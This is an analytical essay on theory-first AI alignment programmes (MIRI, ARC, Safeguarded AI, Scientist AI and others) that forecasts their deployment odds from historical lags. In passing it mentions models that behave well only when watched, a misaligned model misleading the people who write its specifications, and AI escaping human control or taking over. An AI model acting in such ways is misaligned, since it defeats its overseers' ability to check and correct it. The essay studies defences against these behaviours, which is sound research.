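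Shannon therefore proposed an approximation. The machine looks a few moves ahead and scores each position it could reach, with 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook and so on, plus small adjustments for weak pawns and freedom of movement. It assumes the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the machine. In one of Shannon's examples, White has three possible moves, and Black's best replies to them lead to scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White should choose the first.

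UC Irvine's lecture notes for *ICS 180A, Spring 1997* describe an early program for the IBM 704 that played full chess like a passable amateur. Other researchers added alpha–beta pruning, which skips moves that can't affect the choice. In Shannon's example, once the search has established that White's first move guarantees +1, it can reject the second as soon as it finds the reply that leads to −7.

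IBM's Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, 47 years after Shannon's paper. Like the program Shannon described, it looked ahead, assumed good replies and scored the resulting positions. But it also used 480 special-purpose chips and a scoring formula with about 8,000 features (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001, *Deep Blue*). In its longer searches during the match, it examined an average of 126 million positions a second. It had lost to Kasparov in 1996, and the team spent the vast majority of the time before the rematch designing, testing and tuning the scoring formula. Some of the new features corrected weaknesses the team had seen in games against grandmasters.

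Shannon's advice on how to approximate did not last as well as the basic idea. He preferred programs that examined only promising moves. Chess Programming Wiki's *Claude Shannon* reports that these were the most popular until the 1970s, when faster computers made it better to examine every move to a fixed depth. Deep Blue combined the two approaches.

It took 47 years to beat the champion, which is a much harder standard than first deployment. Shops were selling home chess computers by about 1977, so first deployment took about 27 years.

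Chess also differs from alignment in having sharply defined rules and a sharply defined goal, which is partly why Shannon chose it. Nobody has a comparable definition of good behaviour for an AI. More computing power can only help an exhaustive chess program, but it gives the diamond-making program more ways to find and exploit a flaw in its instructions. Critics have concluded that assuming unlimited computing power may make alignment harder, not simpler. *Unbounded analysis* partly answers them by arguing that very capable systems may behave more like idealised ones than today's systems do.

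The essay also admits that theorists can't run programs for imaginary computers, so some of their mistakes go unnoticed, and that they may simplify away the hard part of a problem. Suppose an AI must verify that a successor it designs will have the same goals. A theorist could assume that the AI can simulate the successor exactly. But the AI would then have to be larger than its successor, so the solution would not cover an AI that builds something more capable than itself.

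### MIRI and agent foundations

MIRI made this kind of work its main focus in 2013, under the name agent foundations. Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* lists open problems that include how an agent should model a world it is part of, how it should make decisions, and how it should reason about a more capable successor. Another is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about mathematical facts that an agent has not had time to work out. For example, someone who hasn't calculated the trillionth digit of π should give it a 50 per cent chance of being even.

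In 2016 MIRI researchers published logical induction, an algorithm for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. They proved that no efficient betting strategy could make unlimited profits against its probabilities while risking only a limited amount. The algorithm is far too slow to use, so it solves the problem only in principle, as Shannon's method did for perfect chess.

Outside experts disagreed about the value of this work. In 2016 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy asked twelve anonymous reviewers to assess recent MIRI papers. It then compared MIRI's output to what a bright but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016) is a response that includes an explanation of MIRI's method by its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. A year later Open Philanthropy made a much larger grant,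 partly because a machine-learning researcher had praised the work on logical induction.

MIRI shifted most of its effort to a more engineering-heavy programme in 2017, and by the end of 2020 its leaders judged that this had "largely failed". In its next strategy update, MIRI (2024) said it was very unlikely that the alignment field would make progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. It made policy and public communication its priorities, and later that year parted ways with its agent foundations team. Several members of the team then looked for funding to continue independently.

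This judgement about speed depended on a short deadline. In an autumn 2023 poll answered by most of MIRI's researchers, the median forecast for human-level AI was nine years away. Lisa, a MIRI staff member, disagreed with the new priorities and argued that research remained MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term. A reader replied that perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, many with similar assumptions, and that physics had sometimes advanced suddenly after decades of confusion. Such a small number of attempts is weak evidence that the problem is insoluble, but it also gives little reason to expect a solution within nine years.

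### The Alignment Research Center

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded in 2021, studies the kind of neural networks that companies already use. It wants to explain mechanistically why a network behaves as it does, and use that explanation to predict what the network will do in untested situations. ARC does not expect people to understand these explanations, which could be as large as the network itself, so an algorithm would process them instead.

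ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example of how knowing what causes a failure could make its probability easier to estimate. Suppose an AI causes a catastrophe only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of all three is 10⁻¹⁸, so a developer who ran the AI on random inputs would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see a catastrophe once. Someone who knew the three conditions were required and independent could estimate each probability separately and multiply them, which would take about 3 million runs in total.

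ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that an explanation can always do at least as well as random testing. For any type of network, there should be an estimator that takes the network's weights (its adjustable numbers), an explanation of limited length and a tolerance ε, and satisfies two conditions:

- average squared error ≤ ε² × variance of the network's output
- running time ≤ a constant × the time for 1/ε² runs of the network

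Random sampling with 1/ε² runs achieves the same accuracy. If ε is 0.01, both methods can use as much computing as about 10,000 runs, and both typically miss the true average by about a hundredth of the output's usual variation. ARC requires the estimator to work across many randomly chosen versions of the question, to stop the explanation from simply containing the answer.

The estimator must also be mechanistic, a term ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, its estimates can never rely on the assumption that unexamined cases resemble examined ones. This rule is meant to protect against a model that behaves well only when it is being watched.

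In simple cases, an exact calculation can replace sampling. For example, an artificial neuron might add up its weighted inputs and output the total if it is positive, or 0 if it isn't. If it has two independent inputs that each follow a standard bell curve, with weights of 0.6 and 0.8, the variance of the total is 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. The total therefore follows the same bell curve, and the neuron's average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An average of 10,000 random runs would typically be off by about 0.006.

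The totals in later layers no longer follow an exact bell curve. The algorithm in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) therefore tracks cumulants, which are numbers that describe a distribution's average, spread and departures from a bell curve. It calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before. The team proved that, for a fixed number of layers and high enough precision, the algorithm beats sampling by a factor that grows with the network's width (the number of neurons in each layer). The proof covers only neurons whose output is a polynomial function of their input, which excludes the common type above, so the team tested that type by experiment.

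| Hidden layers (256 neurons each) | Best versions of the algorithm compared with sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times better |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times better |
| 8 | Worse than sampling once it tracks fourth-order cumulants |

The algorithm also has an advantage on rare events. With about as much computation as 5,695 random runs, it estimated probabilities as low as one in 570,000 with a typical error of under 30 per cent. That many random runs would almost always have found no such events. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and the current code is slower in practice because some minor steps take up most of the running time.

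A network with four hidden layers of this size has about 330,000 weights. The team drew the weights at random instead of training them, which is the main limitation, because training creates structure that the algorithm's guarantees do not cover. Wu and colleagues successfully used their estimates to train a tiny network to imitate another, but slightly less efficiently than the ordinary method. In 2025 ARC reported substantial but incomplete progress on networks with two layers of weights, with only the second layer trained. ARC has also opened a public contest to improve its estimates for random networks.

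ARC plans to watch a network's training and record each piece of structure as it appears. Finding the explanation should take about as long as the training itself, roughly doubling the total computing time. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn anything from the finished code except what it does. If a network's weights could be scrambled in this way, studying them after training would be hopeless, which is one reason to watch the training.

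In a personal account from 2026, Mike Winer of ARC writes that the organisation doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into a better estimate, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". ARC has also done little recent work on how to define the behaviour it wants. It hopes to detect when a model gives a good answer for the wrong reasons, but Winer can't say how that would work. An outside critique, *ARC's research agenda*, calls the mathematics solid but the safety side unclear, and Winer's account largely supports that description.

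Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. He estimates a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and regards ARC's work as the most promising backup. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before such AI makes its researchers obsolete. He thinks it very likely that everything a computer does has a good explanation, but less likely than not that finding explanations for neural networks is practical. If the approach is going to fail, he sees a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. Christiano gave these figures while recruiting staff, so he had a reason to sound hopeful, though few leaders of research programmes publish such low odds of achieving their main goals.

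### Guaranteed safe AI and the UK programme

Guaranteed safe AI would apply formal verification to what an AI does in the world. David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and others set it out in a 2024 paper. The approach has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines which outcomes are acceptable; and a verifier, which checks a proof that the AI will meet the specification if the world model is correct.

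Suppose an AI controls the temperature of a chemical tank, which must stay within 2 degrees of its target. In the world model, the controller halves any deviation each minute, and outside disturbances then change the temperature by at most 1 degree. If the deviation is 2 degrees or less, it will be at most ½ × 2 + 1 = 2 degrees a minute later, so it can never exceed the limit. The range from −2 to +2 is a certificate, which is easy to check even if it was hard to find. But if real disturbances can reach 1.5 degrees, the deviation can grow to 2.5, and the proof no longer applies to the tank.

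Critics concentrate on the world model. In 2024 Andrew Dickson argued that proofs apply to symbols, and that nobody can model people, biology or other complex parts of the world completely enough to prove that an AI won't cause harm through them. Supporters reply that a model can allow for a range of possibilities instead of being exact, and that the system can compare its observations with the model while it runs and switch to a backup controller if they don't match. That is a good answer for a chemical tank or a power grid, where engineers already know most of what can go wrong, but it is much less convincing for an AI that can talk to millions of people.

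The largest test of the approach is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in mid-2024 with Dalrymple as director. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries with mathematical guarantees. The demonstration was meant to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", a system that lets an AI act only when a proof shows the action is safe enough.

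In November 2025 ARIA was about to choose a team to develop specialised AI for the programme, but it cancelled the selection and moved the £18 million set aside for it into tools for writing and checking proofs. Dalrymple had come to expect that ordinary commercial models would soon have most of the necessary abilities. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he said that every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected.

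*Safeguarded AI*, the new thesis that the current director, Ammann, published in May 2026, drops the aim of building consensus around gatekeepers because timely international agreement has become less likely. It focuses instead on making society more resilient. Theorists on the programme are looking for a common mathematical language in which AI agents and people can describe software, machines and uncertain environments. Ammann compares the most ambitious version to Codd's relational model and the SQL products built on it. The first applications are in cybersecurity, where DARPA's HACMS trials showed that verified software could withstand expert attackers. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first product was a verified firewall for connections between sites such as power stations and waterworks.

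The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027, and Ammann expects the most important applications to come later, from other people. She lists several open questions, including whether the AI models that write the proofs will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. A proof checker can reject a false proof, but people still need AI help to write and review specifications, and a misaligned model could mislead them.

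The change of plan makes success more likely but less relevant to the original goal. AI agents have verified the xv6 kernel, which suggests that better tools could quickly produce more verified software. A secure firewall would make it harder for an AI to break into a power station, but it wouldn't show that the AI itself was safe.

One outside estimate is that provably safe AI will take 3 to 15 years. "Provably safe AI" could mean anything from a verified controller for one machine to a guarantee about a general-purpose AI, and 3 years is much more plausible for the controller.

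### Three other programmes

Bengio's Scientist AI would try to understand the world without having goals of its own. It would keep several theories of how the world works, give each a probability, and use them to answer questions. It could act as a guardrail by estimating how likely another AI's proposed action is to cause harm and blocking the action if the risk is too high. Suppose it gives three theories probabilities of 60, 39 and 1 per cent, and the chance of harm under each is 0, 0.1 and 90 per cent respectively. The overall risk is about 0.9 per cent, nearly all of it from the least likely theory, and a guardrail that used only the most likely theory would put the risk at zero.

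In 2024 Bengio and colleagues proved limits on the risk that such a guardrail could overlook, under idealised assumptions about how it learns. Bengio set out the full proposal in 2025 and founded a non-profit, LawZero, to build it. No real system can consider every theory, so LawZero will have to train a neural network to approximate the probabilities, and the network could be wrong in ways the proofs do not cover. Another objection is that companies want AI that can act as well as answer questions. Using Scientist AI as a guardrail partly answers this, because companies could still sell agents.

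Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, first published in 2018, aims to prove that an agent will learn to act well in a world too complicated for it to model fully. The agent considers many sets of probabilities instead of one and prepares for the worst of them. By 2025 Kosoy and Alexander Appel had proved limits on how much such an agent loses while it learns. The results are mathematically careful, but they concern abstract decision problems that are still very different from the networks that companies train. Kosoy's supporters accept this because they doubt that any method without such foundations can be trusted with a very capable AI.

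Singular learning theory starts from mathematics that Sumio Watanabe developed around 2000. It measures a model's effective complexity with a number called the learning coefficient, λ. In ordinary statistical models, λ is half the number of parameters. In a neural network it can be much lower, because many settings of the weights give the same behaviour. For example, if a model predicts y = abx and the true answer is always 0, any setting with a = 0 or b = 0 is correct, and λ is ½ instead of 1.

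Researchers at Timaeus, a non-profit founded in 2023, and their colleagues have estimated λ in small language models and found that changes in it help identify distinct stages of training. They hope eventually to detect dangerous abilities or goals as they form. Watanabe's theorems describe an idealised form of learning that companies' training methods only resemble. A change in λ also indicates that something in the model has changed, but not whether the change is dangerous.

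### How far each programme has got

All six programmes have reached the statement stage. None has shown its central idea working in an AI system of realistic size, so none has a date for demonstration, first deployment or routine use.

| Programme | Statement | Main result so far | What would count as a demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 2013 | Logical induction, 2016 | A capable AI whose design depends on the theory |
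| ARC's mechanistic estimates | 2022 | Beating sampling on random networks, 2026 | Beating sampling on a trained language model |
| Guaranteed safe AI | 2024 | Framework, with tools in development | An AI controlling real equipment under a checked guarantee |
| Scientist AI | 2025 | Risk limits under idealised assumptions | A guardrail that reliably blocks a capable agent's harmful actions |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 2018 | Limits on losses while learning, 2025 | A practical learning system with the proven properties |
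| Singular learning theory | About 2000 | Stages of training in small language models | Finding and correcting a safety problem in a large model |

Some of these start dates are debatable. ARC's is 2022, when it published its paper on estimating quantities without a full proof, but it adopted the matching sampling principle only in 2025. The start date for singular learning theory is when Watanabe developed the mathematics, more than 20 years before anyone organised a research programme to use it for alignment.

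A programme may also deploy a by-product first, as Project Everest did with some of its most widely used software. If a power company installs Safeguarded AI's firewall in 2028, the programme's tools will have reached first deployment four years after the programme began, but the gatekeeper it set out to build will not have been deployed.

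## Forecasting those programmes from the historical record

The six alignment programmes are between one and about 26 years old. The lags of the 20 theory-first methods show how often a method of a given age reached users within the next few years. If half of such programmes eventually succeed, these lags imply that each of the six has a 3 to 11 per cent chance of first deployment in the next five years. The 50 per cent success rate is a guess, and the calculation assumes that research continues at its past speed, which AI has already begun to change.

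### The chance for an unfinished programme

A forecaster can't simply subtract a programme's age from the median lag, because the programme may never reach users at all. The calculation needs four quantities:

- p, the share of programmes that ever reach first deployment
- F(t), the share of lags that are t years or less, among programmes that do deploy
- a, the programme's present age
- h, the number of years ahead

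The chance of deployment within h years is then

p[F(a + h) − F(a)] / [1 − pF(a)]

The numerator is the share of all programmes that deploy between ages a and a + h. The denominator is the share that still have no users at age a, including those that never deploy.

Suppose the lags follow a lognormal distribution (their logarithms follow a bell curve) with a median of 18 years. If the natural logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.6, about two-thirds of lags fall between 10 and 33 years, F(5) is 0.016 and F(10) is 0.164.

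If 1,000 programmes all eventually deploy, 16 will do so by age 5 and 164 by age 10. A programme without users at age 5 then has a 15 per cent chance (148 in 984) of having some by age 10. If only half of the 1,000 ever deploy, the figures are 8 and 82, and the chance is 7 per cent (74 in 992).

For a young programme, the chance is almost proportional to p, the share of programmes that ever deploy. If p is only a tenth, the chance falls to 1.5 per cent. We can't estimate p from the historical table, because it contains only methods that reached users.

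Open Philanthropy used a similar calculation to estimate when human-level AI will arrive, given that nobody had built it by 2020. It published a family of rules, the best known of which is Laplace's rule. After n failed attempts, this rule puts the chance of success on the next attempt at 1/(n + 2). If each year counts as one attempt, a five-year-old programme has a 45 per cent chance of success in the next five years. This is far too high for these programmes, because the rule assumes a 50 per cent chance in the first year. If the first-year chance is 2 per cent instead, the same kind of rule gives 8 per cent. The forecaster has to choose the first-year chance by judgement, as with p.

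### The same calculation with the historical lags

Only one of the 20 methods, differential privacy, had users within five years. Four of the other 19 reached users in the next five years, which is 21 per cent, or 10 per cent if half of all programmes fail. One of those four, sequential decoding, took roughly ten years. If it took 11, the figures drop to 16 and 8 per cent.

Counts this small jump about from one age to the next, so a smooth curve is more useful for comparing programmes. The historical lags have a median of 17.5 years, and their logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.71. A lognormal curve with those values gives the following chances of first deployment in the next five years:

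| Programme | Age in 2026 | If all such programmes deploy | If half do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 13 | 27% | 11% |
| ARC's mechanistic estimates | 4 | 16% | 8% |
| Guaranteed safe AI | 2 | 10% | 5% |
| Scientist AI | 1 | 7% | 3% |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 8 | 23% | 11% |
| Singular learning theory | 26 | 27% | 6% |

The chance in the last column rises with age at first, then falls because a long wait is evidence of failure. After 26 years without users, a programme's chance of ever having any has dropped from 50 to 22 per cent. Counting 26 years may be wrong for singular learning theory, since nobody organised a programme to apply it to alignment until about 2023. Counting from that year also gives 6 per cent, but in this case because the programme is so young.

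If the six programmes succeeded or failed independently, there would be a 37 per cent chance that at least one had users within five years. A by-product such as Safeguarded AI's firewall would count towards that figure, so it overstates the chance of getting a method that makes advanced AI safe.

The curve can also be tested on a case whose outcome is known. In 1990 Gallager's codes were 30 years old and unused, and the formula gives them an 11 per cent chance of deployment within 15 years. Television viewers were using them in 2005. Events with an 11 per cent chance do happen, but anyone using the formula to choose research projects would probably have passed over the codes.

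### How far AI has speeded up theory

Mathematical conjectures used to be settled very slowly. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when mathematicians proposed and settled each one. To include the unsolved ones, it used a Kaplan–Meier estimate, which counts an open problem as unsolved for as long as it has been known and assumes nothing about what happens afterwards. Half of the conjectures took more than about 100 years to settle. The times followed an exponential curve, which means that an open conjecture had about a 3 per cent chance of being settled in the next five years, regardless of its age. The sample contains only conjectures famous enough to be remembered, and these may be the hardest ones.

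The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For roughly 90 years, it was an open question whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a group of about 10,000 AI agents proved that it can, 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model needed 17 more hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

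The 88-hour figure excludes a good deal of preparation. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute had set out four versions of exactly what would count as a solution, and OpenAI gave the different versions to separate groups of agents. About 100 agents had first solved a related problem for fluids without viscosity, which led OpenAI's staff to move agents from other problems to this one. The staff also passed useful ideas between groups. OpenAI's proof uses an outside force, which most experts left out of the problem. Scientific American credits the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with realising that such a force might be enough to make the equations break down.

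Some problems in alignment theory, like the Navier–Stokes problem, are mathematical statements to prove or disprove. Examples include limits on how much an agent loses while it learns and the claim that an algorithm beats sampling on a given type of network. AI agents should be able to prove many such results once somebody has stated them. But a proof checker can't decide whether a definition of "safe" is the right one, as the xv6 team found when its agents proved a worthless theorem about crashes.

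Tests of AI agents show a similar division. The evaluation group METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), that length doubled about every four months on METR's original tasks, whose results a computer can check. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are still improving fast. But Newsroom America also reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Judging an unfinished theory of alignment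 is probably closer to those two tasks than to writing code.

Even well-defined research work goes less smoothly inside companies than in tests. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such company data with forecasts extrapolated from benchmarks. The forecasts overstated the length of task that agents finish 80 per cent of the time by a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. Real projects are messier than tests, and their staff give agents different kinds of work, so the gap does not show that the test results are wrong.

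The best measurement of the overall effect comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises its main finding, that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution to the research probably explains most of the increase. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the figure properly. The figure also measures the progress of AI models, and no comparable figure exists for alignment theory.

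### Three times the speed

Suppose AI makes everything about a programme run three times as fast from now on. The programme then progresses as far in five calendar years as it would once have done in 15. In the illustration with p = 0.5, the formula uses F(20) instead of F(10), and the chance of deployment within five years rises from 7 to about 28 per cent.

But Amazon's year-long trial of its verified authorisation engine suggests that adoption may not speed up. In the historical table, about three-quarters of the time to first deployment came before the demonstration. Suppose the same is true of the illustrative programme, and only the research gets faster.

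A programme that would once have taken 13 years and 4 months then just meets the five-year limit. Its research would have taken 10 years, and half of that work is already complete. The remaining half now takes 1 year and 8 months, and adoption still takes 3 years and 4 months, for a total of 5 years. Longer programmes miss the limit, though with faster adoption any programme of up to 20 years would have met it.

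| Speed of research | Chance within 5 years if adoption speeds up equally | If adoption does not speed up |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 7% | 7% |
| Twice as fast | 18% | 12% |
| Three times as fast | 28% | 15% |

Slow adoption therefore removes nearly two-thirds of the gain from tripling the speed of research. Even if AI finished all the remaining research instantly, the chance would reach only 28 per cent, the same as if research and adoption both ran three times as fast.

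Faster AI research also brings forward the date by which alignment researchers need a solution. If AI speeds up alignment theory and AI development equally but adoption keeps its old speed, theory is less likely to be deployed in time. Suppose that AI more capable than people would arrive in ten years at the old pace. The illustrative programme would have an 18 per cent chance of deployment by then. If both kinds of research double in speed, the deadline moves to five years from now. Theorists still get the equivalent of ten years' research, but the chance of deployment before the deadline drops to 12 per cent. If both triple in speed, it drops to 7 per cent.

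To come out ahead, theory would have to gain more from AI than AI development does. There is some reason to hope that it will, because theorists need much less computing power than people running experiments on large models. The computing power those experiments require could slow AI development even when the researchers are themselves AIs. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, still thinks such a slowdown plausible, although he expects AI progress to become two to three times faster once AI research is fully automated. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and suggests that it could also work on alignment.

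ARC's director, Paul Christiano, expects less help from AI. In *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) he warns that conceptual research by AI may remain "slop" optimised to look good in the short term, and that people may not understand AI solutions in unfamiliar areas quickly enough to trust them. If current methods fail, he thinks governments and companies could probably delay dangerous AI by months or years, but that a delay of even four years is less likely than not. Getting access to models is another difficulty. The model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem was not publicly available, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, and ARC is recruiting someone whose job includes securing access to models and computing power.

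### Are these the right cases?

All these figures treat databases, codes and ciphers as fair comparisons for alignment. Many sceptics of theory would choose other examples, in which practice usually came first. People gambled for thousands of years before anyone worked out the mathematics of probability, and central banks are centuries older than macroeconomics. Thomas Newcomen built his steam engine in 1712, but Sadi Carnot didn't explain what limits the efficiency of such engines until 1824. Supporters of theory can point to radio, which followed from James Clerk Maxwell's equations, or to nuclear weapons, whose designers already understood most of the physics.

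The steam engine is evidence that an industry can succeed without a theory, which is a reason to expect trial and error to solve alignment first, or to choose a lower value of p. Unlike the historical table, it provides no evidence about how long a theory takes to reach users when theorists start first. The steam engine can also support the case for theory. Engineers could tolerate waiting a century for Carnot because a badly understood engine wasted coal or, at worst, killed the people near it. A similar wait would be intolerable if a badly understood AI could permanently escape human control.

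Other sceptics think that theorists make little progress without steady experimental results. An argument can continue in many directions, and an early mistake affects everything built on it unless an experiment exposes it. Fields with little data tend to split into schools that disagree for decades. Albert Einstein's theory of relativity is the usual counterexample, but few others are as good. The historical cases partly support the sceptics, since Robert Gallager tested his decoder by simulation and Stanley Schmidt did the same with the Kalman filter. The lack of experimental results is a serious problem for agent foundations, which has few ways to test its ideas, but ARC and the researchers working on singular learning theory already run experiments on neural networks.

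*Is theory good or bad for AI safety?* argues that people will need more theory to understand AI well enough to make it safe, but that good theorists often fall into "elegance traps", where early success leads them to keep extending one big programme long after it has stopped producing useful ideas. The essay also points out that it is hard to credit a theory for a product, and asks which parts of a mobile phone would not exist without relativity. The same problem affects the historical table. For example, others were close to inventing the Kalman filter, so its short lag is weak evidence of how much Kalman's theory contributed.

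Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) warns that arguments from analogy easily turn into "reference class tennis", in which each side answers one comparison with another. It suggests asking how hard a particular technology is to build and how much AI of a stated ability would help. Theory came first in two of its examples. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated in 1903 that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before one reached space, and the writer Arthur C. Clarke anticipated communications satellites by about 19 years. Both delays are within the range of the historical table, but Epoch AI says it picked these examples because they succeeded. Applying Epoch AI's approach to ARC would mean listing the steps between a small random network and a trained language model and estimating the difficulty of each, which would be more informative than knowing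 that ARC's programme is four years old.

Alignment research also provides a case. Around 2018, researchers proposed several methods for supervising AI systems more capable than the people checking them, such as having two AIs debate in front of a human judge. *What just happened?* argues that the theoretical merits of these proposals had little to do with what the same researchers then built. They worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and companies soon adopted it. It made models visibly better, and OpenAI's testers preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model over 100 times its size. The essay is a hostile account of how safety researchers helped to advance AI, but its author still hopes that theory, in the form of agent foundations, can help align neural networks.

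### Ethereum and Cardano

Cryptocurrency allows an unusually direct comparison of the two ways of working. Ethereum, launched in 2015, lets people run programs called smart contracts that hold and transfer money. Its developers released features quickly and gave its main programming language a syntax familiar to web programmers. Thieves have repeatedly exploited mistakes in these contracts, and in 2016 one took tens of millions of dollars from an investment fund that ran on Ethereum.

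Charles Hoskinson, one of Ethereum's founders, left and started a company to build a rival, Cardano, based on published research. The company's cryptographers proved the security of the protocol by which the network's computers agree on who owns what, and Cardano's programming languages suit formal verification. By the definitions used for the other cases, Cardano reached deployment quickly, because independent users were running the network under a protocol of this kind less than four years after the first paper. But it did not offer smart contracts until 2021, six years after Ethereum, and Ethereum has remained far larger.

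The comparison is only weak evidence against theory. If proof gave a product a decisive advantage, it should have shown up here, where mistakes cost users money almost immediately. But people choose a network partly for the number of others already using it, so Cardano might have stayed behind even if its technology had been better in every respect.

AI developers could face a similar choice between a useful model now and a better-understood one several years later. If customers decide, Cardano's experience suggests that most will take the useful model. A government could instead require the better-understood one, much as the Paris transport operator required its supplier to use the B method.

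### How alignment differs from the past cases

Alignment has no agreed specification, unlike Intel's division circuits or the Navier–Stokes problem. Theorists may have to work out what to prove before AI can help them much with proving it, so a general alignment guarantee will probably take longer to reach deployment than methods such as model checking in chips did. The time those methods took is a better guide to how long a verified controller for one machine would take.

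Only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, so one decision could put a method into use almost at once, much faster than in the historical cases. But those companies could also all reject it, for example because it makes training slower or more expensive. ARC expects its method to roughly double the computing time needed for training, which is a large increase for competing companies to accept.

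Alignment research may have a deadline, so the share of very short lags in the record matters more than the median. An alignment method that arrives after people have lost control of AI may be worthless, whereas Gallager's codes were as useful in 2005 as they would have been in 1975, and nobody was harmed by the wait. Only five of the 20 methods reached users within ten years.

A theory could also become obsolete because the systems it describes have changed. Christiano thinks this is less likely than it sounds. He considers his 2016 description of the kind of AI he expected a good description of AI in 2026, and he expects even smaller changes between now and broadly superhuman AI.

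### What the researchers themselves expect

Christiano estimates a chance of about 10 per cent that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals in time. Those goals are to explain trained models automatically and efficiently, to extend this to models trained on real-world data, and to use those explanations for estimates that sampling can't provide. These are research results, so achieving them would count as a demonstration but not as first deployment.

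The fair comparison is therefore with the time from statement to demonstration, which is known for 17 of the historical methods. Four of them had a demonstration within four years, ARC's present age, and three more had one by year nine. If half of all programmes ever reach a demonstration, ARC has a 10 per cent chance of reaching one in the next five years. The exact match with Christiano's figure is partly luck, because p is a guess and he gave no number of years, but it suggests that his estimate is not unusually optimistic for a programme of this kind.

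Deployment would be less likely, because the median time from demonstration to first deployment in the historical cases was five years. For the method to be useful, ARC would need to succeed several years before the deadline, unless AI companies adopted it faster.

The outside estimate of 3 to 15 years for provably safe AI is harder to compare with the record because the product is undefined. With p at one half, the historical lags give guaranteed safe AI about a 24 per cent chance of some deployment within 15 years. Fifteen years is therefore a reasonable guess for a programme that succeeds, but too short to be a likely upper limit. MIRI's leaders judged that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. The 11 per cent chance for agent foundations fits that judgement, particularly since the programme has lost most of its original funding, which the formula leaves out.

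ARC's work can be worth doing even if its chance of success is low, provided success would matter enough. Christiano estimates that the work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from 20 to 19.6 per cent. If ARC's approach is failing, its researchers may find out within a year. A clear result in either direction would be a much better guide to ARC's prospects than how long 20 other methods took to reach deployment.
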